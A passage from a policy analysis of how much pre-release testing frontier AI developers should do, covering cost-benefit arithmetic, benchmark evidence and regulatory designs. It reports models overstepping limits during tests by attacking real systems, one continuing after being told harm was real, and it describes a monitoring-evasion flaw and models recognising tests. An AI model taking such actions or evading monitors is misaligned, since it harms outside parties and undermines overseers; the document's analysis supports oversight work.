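A company also can't pay more than it has. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. If $20 billion of damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $200 billion.

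A disaster can hurt a developer even when nobody sues. Customers may leave, staff may resign and legislators may impose rules that cost the developer far more than any court award. The 5% figure could therefore be too low. But people can only blame a developer if they know that its model was involved, and customers choose a model mainly for what it does for them. Some of the damage to reputation may also fall on rivals, if the public loses trust in AI companies generally.

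An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to ask how a developer tests its models and to charge careful developers less. However, a liability policy covers only what the developer would owe. If the developer expects to owe 5% of the harm, its premium will reflect that 5%, and the insurer has no reason to care about the rest. Insurers also prefer to base prices on past claims, and there are few for catastrophes involving AI.

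### How much does extra effort find?

Researchers have measured what ordinary testing misses mostly by giving models more tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when a run grew too long, the software replaced the early part with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical testing budget and the largest budget in the study.

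| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
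| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, and a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half of them. Gains on the top two benchmarks also varied widely between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Hackers often get that kind of feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may have to wait days to find out.

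Typical budgets for software tasks were already large, so the small gains there don't show that effort was useless. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. Very little of that improvement can have come after 7.3 million tokens. A rule requiring 7 million tokens would therefore have captured nearly all the benefit of one requiring 10 million, at a lower cost.

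Hacking tests showed no such limit. All ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

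Even so, these runs cost only about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five runs at each of the 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. A developer that stops at a small token budget therefore saves little money, although long runs also take time.

Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. When AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated company network, the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, the chance of seeing no complete attack would have been 70% with one attempt, 34% with three, and 3% with ten.

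Changing the scaffold can have a larger effect than either. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which a single model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. In their own experiment, a very small model working inside a purpose-built system found all nine flaws planted in a piece of software. Without the system's hand-crafted parts, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. Much of the measured ability came from the scaffold, so withholding that model would have done little to stop an attacker who had the scaffold and could plug in another model.

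More effort on the same tasks eventually stops helping. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens. Testers need harder tasks to measure how much further those models can go.

Most of these results come from public benchmarks or government tests. None of the studies compares a developer's own pre-release score with what attackers later achieved, so none directly measures the harm from under-elicitation. But they show that a test can easily miss 10 points or more if it stops too early, at least in mathematics and hacking. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on where the danger threshold is.

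### What do developers promise voluntarily?

If existing incentives were strong enough, developers would presumably explain why their elicitation matches what an attacker could do. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, checked 12 developers' safety frameworks for such an explanation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 90% means the framework covers it in comprehensive detail.

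| Score for justifying elicitation effort | Developers |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

OpenAI earned its score by describing several elicitation strategies in some depth. Anthropic and Microsoft accept that they need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantities. Most of the developers with the best-known models did reasonably well, with xAI the main exception. Most of them therefore take elicitation seriously, even though other people bear some of the harm from under-testing.

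Developers did worse on related questions. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for explaining how they account for later improvements to a model, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

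The frameworks also contain some evidence that competition weakens standards. SaferAI found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own contribution to the risk "would be small". That may be true for each company, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all lower their standards.

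These scores measure companies' written promises rather than their testing. Meta scored 50%, although the Future of Life Institute's comparison, described earlier, found no account of the elicitation methods Meta used on a recent model. A company with a vague framework could still test thoroughly. SaferAI made partly subjective judgements and helped write G42's framework. It also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

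### When is extra effort worth a delay?

Extra elicitation before a launch is worthwhile for society if

chance that a danger is present and missed × chance that the effort finds it × share of the harm then avoided × size of the harm

is greater than the cost of the delay and the testing. "Size of the harm" here means the average loss if the developer launches without noticing the danger. It has to allow for the chance that nobody misuses the model, so a one-in-ten chance of a $100 billion disaster counts as $10 billion.

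With some assumed inputs, suppose that 2% of launches involve a danger that the developer's ordinary tests would miss. Four more weeks of elicitation would find it a quarter of the time, and the developer's response would then prevent half of the harm. If the harm is $10 billion, the expected benefit is

2% × 25% × 50% × $10 billion = $25 million

If each day of delay costs society $5 million, after allowing for the sales that rivals pick up, a 28-day delay costs $140 million. If the harm is $100 billion, the extra testing brings a benefit of $250 million, and society comes out $110 million ahead. The benefit falls in proportion to the harm, so the testing breaks even when the harm is $56 billion and isn't worth the delay when the harm is smaller.

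This calculation can organise the disagreement but not settle it, because nobody knows the inputs well. If the chance of a missed danger is 0.2% instead of 2%, the $100 billion case is worth only $25 million and fails the test too. But someone who thinks an AI-enabled pandemic could cost trillions of dollars will support a long delay even at 0.2%.

The length of the delay is easier to estimate and to change. Developers can often run tests alongside other work before a launch. If four weeks of testing adds only five days, the delay costs $25 million, roughly equal to the benefit in the $10 billion case. If it adds no delay, the main cost is the evaluation itself, about $2.9 million in the earlier estimate, and the benefit is more than eight times that.

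A four-week test can also be worth the delay overall even though its last weeks aren't. Suppose the first week has a 15% chance of finding the danger and the other three weeks together add 10 percentage points. In the $100 billion case, the first week brings $150 million in benefits for $35 million of delay. The remaining three weeks bring $100 million in benefits for $105 million of delay, so launching after one week would be slightly better. AISI's finding that each gain takes more effort than the last makes this pattern likely, although a difficult new scaffold may take weeks to build and reveal nothing until it works.

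The formula leaves out false alarms. If extra effort wrongly flags 5% of the safe models, and each error delays launch by another 28 days, the expected cost is 98% × 5% × $140 million, or about $7 million per launch. That is more than a quarter of the benefit in the $10 billion case. False alarms can happen, as when the automated judge misclassified Claude Sonnet 4's refusals as successful attacks.

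The government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 may have been a costly overreaction of this kind. According to Riegler and colleagues, the reported trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

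### The developer's own sum

A developer that expects to bear 5% of the harm will count only 5% of the benefit of finding it. The table assumes that the delay costs the developer the same $5 million a day that it costs society. The developer's real loss could easily be higher, because it includes sales that go to rivals.

| Size of the harm | Benefit to society | Benefit to the developer | Cost of 28 days' delay |
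|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $25m | $1.25m | $140m |
| $100 billion | $250m | $12.5m | $140m |
| $1 trillion | $2.5bn | $125m | $140m |

In the $10 billion case, both the developer and society do better if the model launches without the extra four weeks of testing. At $100 billion their interests conflict, because the testing would leave society $110 million better off and the developer $127.5 million worse off. The developer wouldn't choose to wait unless the harm exceeded about $1.1 trillion, 20 times society's break-even point.

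The conflict remains even when testing causes no delay. In the $10 billion case, a $2.9 million evaluation brings society $25 million in expected benefits but saves the developer only $1.25 million. A developer that cared only about profit would skip it. This is a stronger argument for a minimum than the one about long delays, since it doesn't assume a huge catastrophe.

Leading developers test more than this calculation predicts. They may expect to bear more than 5% of the harm, or their managers and staff may care about safety for its own sake. Elicitation also has commercial value, since a scaffold that brings out a model's best coding can go into a product. But this gives developers much more reason to find out how well a model writes software than how well it could help someone make a weapon.

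Competition also affects the third term in the formula. If one developer finds a danger and holds back its model while a rival releases a similar one, attackers can use the rival's model, and the delay may prevent very little harm. A minimum that covers both companies would prevent more, as long as attackers can't turn to a capable open-weight model or one from a developer the rule doesn't cover.

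### Mythos and the value of finding a danger

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected partners and did not plan a general release. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Independent tests supported much of this. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a simulated network attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. It completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

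The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

This case supports both sides. Supporters of a minimum can point out that a frontier model did have a dangerous capability, and that knowing about it changed the release. That makes it harder to argue that the chance of danger is negligible or that developers would ignore what they found. Opponents can reply that Anthropic restricted the model without any law requiring it to, and gave up sales to do so.

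Mythos is weaker evidence about *under*-testing, because Anthropic found the danger. The model solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks on a small budget, so even a fairly light test would probably have raised concern. Extra effort matters more for a model close to a threshold. We also can't infer much from Anthropic's decision about what a less cautious developer would have done with the same result.

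How much harm Anthropic prevented depends partly on how soon others caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI identifies it and Mythos Preview as the two models well above the previous trend. If attackers could soon get similar help elsewhere, the restriction may have delayed them only briefly. Even a few weeks could be valuable, though, if Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws in that time.

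### When testing causes the harm

Some of the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, which are often cited to argue for stricter oversight, happened because of testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents happened during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

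The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. All four incidents that Anthropic found came from evaluations built by the same outside partner.

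The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as good elicitation often requires. A minimum that led more outside teams to run more tests like this would create more chances for the same mistake. If each four-week test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 billion accident, that risk would add $1 million to the test's expected cost. This is small next to $140 million of delay, but it is a large part of the cost when testing causes no delay. Outsiders would bear much of it, as Hugging Face did when it had to detect and contain the attack by OpenAI's models.

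The immediate failure in these accidents was in containing the models during tests, so the accidents don't show that developers tested too little before release. A longer test in the same faulty environment could have done more damage, so a rule that requires more elicitation should also require secure test environments.

When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic calls the models' behaviour in the incidents misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, never hid evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

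Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But security companies ask models to attack test systems, and they can misconfigure an environment as easily as an evaluator can. They could learn about the behaviour before that happens from follow-up tests like Anthropic's.

### Do high scores mean real danger?

A test can overstate danger as well as miss it. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers behind a large biology trial. The trial tested whether that kind of knowledge helps a beginner do the laboratory work.

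Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without their safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

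Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but that difference narrowly missed significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial can't rule out a meaningful effect because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

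Participants may also have under-elicited the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools or more skilled users could produce a larger effect.

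This is the best evidence here against assuming that a high benchmark score means a large harm. More elicitation on written biology questions would only have raised scores that already seemed to overstate how much the models could help a novice. The evidence applies much less to hacking, where the model can carry out the attack itself and doesn't depend on a person's laboratory skills.

The result changed some experts' views of the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing the result, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who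 answered again after learning the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

Their answers also give a rough way to replace one of the invented inputs. When they imagined a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An extra 0.4% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion. With the other inputs unchanged, four more weeks of elicitation would be worth

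2% × 25% × 50% × $4 billion = $10 million

That would cover the $2.9 million evaluation and only about one extra day of delay at $5 million a day. The figure could be far too low, because it covers only one year and an outbreak could cost much more than $1 trillion. It could also be too high, because it attributes to one model a risk that several similar models might share. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

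A trial like this is hard to fit into a launch schedule. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR's post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release.

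No launch would have to wait for these trials, so they would cost very little compared with a month's delay. But the plan works only if developers can strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. The post acknowledges that the plan wouldn't work for irreversible releases, which would include published weights.

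## Which forms of the rule answer which objections?

A rule could require developers to spend 20 days on elicitation, or to draw out as much from a model as attackers could, or only to publish what elicitation they did. It could also place outside evaluators inside the company, or require no testing and make developers pay for any harm. Each form answers some of the objections but not others.

### A fixed number of days

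An input rule gives developers a date to plan around, so a company that starts early enough can often avoid any delay. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, see the same advantage in any fixed-length assessment, because both sides can plan other work around it. But they warn that a hard end date may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. A minimum avoids this problem only if testers can continue after day 20, and managers with a launch date may not let them.

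The rule does little to answer the other objections. A small company would spend roughly as much on compliance as a large one, and Team A's 12 days of rewording prompts would satisfy the rule. An input rule works best against developers who would otherwise test for only a few days.

### Matching the attacker

An outcome rule would catch Team A, at least if officials could get a higher score with methods available at the time. It is also the form most likely to cause a long delay, since nobody knows in advance how much work a test will need. As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the parties to an assessment of flexible length agree beforehand on completion criteria and a maximum duration. For elicitation, testers might stop when three new set-ups in a row had failed to raise the score, or after 40 days at most. If they ran out of time, the developer would have to treat the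 result as uncertain, not as a pass.

Small companies would gain nothing from this form and might also have to pay for research into what attackers can do. A government could reduce that cost by publishing a description of the attackers that developers must match.

California could move towards either an input or an outcome rule. In November 2026 its administration recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the recommendation, specifies neither a number of days nor a standard for elicitation.

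### Disclosure without a minimum

Disclosure causes almost no delay and costs little. Even the highest estimate quoted earlier for a federal reporting rule was about $169,000 per company. Disclosure also lets officials collect evidence before they commit to stricter rules, although Ziosi accepts that waiting could leave society exposed.

Disclosure can expose a weak test if the law asks for specific facts, such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed, but someone then has to act on those facts. A bank that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks customers' data, and much less reason to care whether it could help a stranger attack a hospital. Market pressure alone is unlikely to correct under-testing, because most of the harm falls on people who don't buy the model. Disclosure would be much more useful if a regulator could order a better test.

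### Liability or insurance

In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay for only 5% of a disaster, because victims might not trace the attack or win in court, and the company couldn't pay in full. Suppose the law made developers pay without proof of fault, so that victims always won once they had traced the attack. The developer's share would rise to 12.5%. If the developer also had to insure the full damage, at a premium that reflected the risk, its share would be 50%.

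With the figures from the previous section, that developer would accept a 28-day delay once the possible harm reached about $112 billion, down from $1.1 trillion and much closer to society's break-even point of $56 billion. Liability could therefore remove most of the gap in incentives without rules on how to test, and each developer could decide whether more testing was worth the delay.

The obstacle is finding an insurer. Lorica doubts that a market could work until someone can price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. He also asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Small developers have few assets to lose, so without insurance, liability hardly deters them, and if insurance were compulsory, they might not be able to afford it. An insurer might also demand an independent evaluation before quoting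 a price, which would in effect be a private testing minimum.

Some legislators want liability-like duties as well as testing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under which developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court. Amy Klobuchar, one of the three senators leading the talks, says any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test models. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text.

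### The case for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to its safety staff's. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

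Evaluators already embedded in a developer also see models before the release process begins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Testing required only just before release would also have come too late, however many days of elicitation the rule required.

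Embedding evaluators could also shorten delays, because they would already have contracts, security clearance and knowledge of the systems, and could test early versions while training continued. Preventing an incident can also save the developer time. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Embedded evaluators are more likely to notice box-ticking than an auditor who sees only a report. Someone who can read Team A's logs and talk to its engineers might well ask why the model's programs kept stopping after 30 seconds.

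### The case against

The evidence for embedded evaluators comes from a few short pilots and reveals little about elicitation. METR's work at Anthropic concerned monitoring. Its later investigation at OpenAI, with the research group Redwood Research, lasted six days, and the investigators couldn't query the model involved in the attack. Charnock and colleagues leave pre-release evaluations out of their paper because they say these typically need only ordinary access to the final model. That assumption is questionable for dangerous capabilities, since testers may need to fine-tune the model or switch off its refusals.

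Evaluators are also scarce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person a year, the team would cost $700,000 for the pilot, or $2.1 million for a full year. Placing a permanent team of six at each of the five to eight companies that Brookings expected SB 53 to cover would take 30 to 48 evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that organisations may have to move staff away from pre-deployment evaluations to do this work, so embedding could lengthen the queue for release tests.

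Small developers would struggle to bear the cost, but current proposals mostly spare them. Mowshowitz rejects the charge that California's AB 1 and SB 27 would favour the leading companies, since the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies.

Developers worry about secrets and lawsuits. An evaluator may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment, and a court can order the release of an evaluator's writing, as one did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Other industries manage similar risks. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Such waiting periods also make an evaluator less likely to go easy on a future employer. If embedding evaluators at AI companies stays voluntary, the companies that agree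 to it take on legal and reputational risks that the others avoid, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

A company can also offer less access than its description of that access suggests. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's pre-approval. OpenAI replied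 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The publication terms are mixed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, and says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

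Anthropic has gone further by giving METR employee-level access to its systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). But METR's access still depends on Anthropic's invitation. AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators, much as the Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from factories. That would make evaluators less afraid of losing access, although long contact with the same staff could still make them too friendly. State assignment also wouldn't, by itself, give their findings any weight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings count for little in companies' decisions.

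### The five forms compared

| Form | Delay | Cost to small developers | Box-ticking | Under-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input rule | Predictable, and often avoidable with an early start | High for their budgets | Serious risk | Stops very short tests but not poor ones |
| Outcome rule | Potentially long unless capped | High, and they may have to study attackers | Smaller risk if officials run their own tests | Tackles it directly, but breaches can be hard to prove |
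| Disclosure only | Almost none | Low | Serious risk if the required facts are vague | Exposes weak tests but doesn't stop them |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, unless they can hold up a launch | High if the rule covers them | Small risk with broad access and real independence | Could reveal it, but the pilots have mostly examined other risks |
| Liability or insurance | The developer decides | Could be prohibitive if insurance is compulsory | Small risk unless insurers rely on checklists | Helps if victims can trace the harm and insurers can cover it |

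The forms can be combined. Specific disclosure adds little burden and makes any of the others easier to enforce. A short fixed minimum plus an outcome standard, as in the Code, rules out the weakest tests and still lets officials challenge a longer test that missed something obvious.

### Ways to cut the burden

Model providers asked the Code's drafters to exempt models that add no risk beyond those already on the market, and the final text excuses such models from external testing. By the earlier estimate, this exemption saves about $580,000 per model, plus any wait for an evaluator. But a model's risk can rise while its scores stay flat. Charnock and colleagues list wider tool access and more computing power per answer among the changes that may invalidate an earlier assessment. Also, if each update can score two points higher than the last and still count as "no more capable", ten updates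 could add 20 points without a full test. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully tested model.

Starting tests on early versions of a model can remove the whole delay. Charnock and colleagues favour testing in parallel with training, and the Code already requires lighter tests along the way. But early results may not hold for the final model. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Conversely, a bad habit can be visible halfway through training but not in the finished model, so testers need both versions.

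Shared test sets would help newcomers most. Apollo Research, which replaced its own evaluation software with an open-source framework, argued in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that evaluators should solve common problems together, such as building secure test environments. It also said that moving its tests into partners' software had been painful. In the $2.9 million estimate, the developer's staff work for three months. If they spent two of those months building and debugging tests, a newcomer that started with finished ones could save nearly $1.2 million. But answers to shared tests can leak into training data, and a flaw in a common test would mislead every developer at once. Evaluators would need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

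Someone would also have to maintain the tests. Lorica would like something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products to independent standards, than to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to risky securities and were paid by the banks that issued them. CalMatters reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators.

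If several governments accepted the same evaluation, it wouldn't have to be repeated for each one. Pasadena Now reports that California's 2025 expert report encouraged coordination with other governments over compliance, and Illinois will accept some federal regimes in place of its own. Suppose three governments each required a separate 20-day test, and the same evaluators had to run them one after another. A developer with 30 days before launch would launch 30 days late, but with a single accepted test it would launch on time. However, one evaluator's mistake would then affect every government that relied on the test. Governments would also have to accept only tests of the same kind, since a compliance audit from Illinois couldn't show that a developer had met the EU's elicitation standard.

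Deadlines for reviewers limit how long a review can delay a release. The US government's voluntary framework asks for up to 30 days with a model, and the FDA has worked to deadlines since the 1990s. The FDA's experience suggests that reviewers may rush as the date approaches. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because OpenAI let them return with more questions. A strict deadline would have ended the investigation after two days. A better rule might let reviewers extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if they explain in writing what they still need to find out.

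Staged release gives some customers the model while testing continues. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and the US framework does it with its trusted partners. At the earlier figure of $5 million a day, a 15-day delay costs society $75 million. If the first customers received 30% of the model's benefits, staging would save $22.5 million of that. Staging wouldn't protect against a partner who misused the model or let someone steal access to it, and it can't work for models whose weights are published.

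### Two developers under two rules

In this invented case, a mid-sized developer has a modest update to a model that it has already tested fully. The update will be ready five business days before its planned launch. A large developer has a much stronger model that will be ready 30 business days before launch.

A flat rule requires both the mid-sized developer and the large developer to test for 20 business days. A tiered rule lets the mid-sized developer use five people to run a five-day comparison with its older model. The large developer must continue testing for 40 days because its model is well beyond anything it has tested before.

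This example assumes that a missed danger would cause $50 billion of harm on average, and that finding it would let the developer prevent half of that harm. The chance of a danger that ordinary tests would miss is 0.04% for the update and 4% for the stronger model. Testing finds such a danger 15% of the time in five days, 25% in 20 days and 35% in 40 days. Each business day of delay costs society $0.3 million for the update and $5 million for the stronger model. A 20-day evaluation costs $2.9 million, and a 40-day evaluation costs twice as much.

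| | Update, flat rule | Update, tiered rule | Stronger model, flat rule | Stronger model, tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (business days) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cost of delay | $4.5m | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Cost of testing | $2.9m | $0.03m | $2.9m | $5.8m |
| Expected harm avoided | $2.5m | $1.5m | $250m | $350m |
| Net result for society | −$4.9m | +$1.5m | +$247m | +$294m |

The flat rule delays the update by three weeks to look for a danger that probably isn't there, but allows the stronger model to be released while further testing is still worthwhile. The tiered rule would cause no delay if evaluators could start testing an early version of the stronger model ten days sooner.

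These results depend on sorting models correctly. If an update that looks modest really carries the 4% risk, and the five-day comparison fails to show that it needs a full test, society would be about $93 million worse off under the tiered rule than under the flat one. When the sorting is right, the tiered rule saves only about $6.4 million per update. The flat rule would therefore be better for updates if more than about 6% of those that qualified for the short test really carried the 4% risk.

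A tier based on company size would sort these two developers correctly but could misclassify their next models. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest requirements in AB 1 would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. If the mid-sized developer spends $60 million, it would still have to assess its models for catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have an embedded evaluator, even if its next model were as strong as the large developer's.
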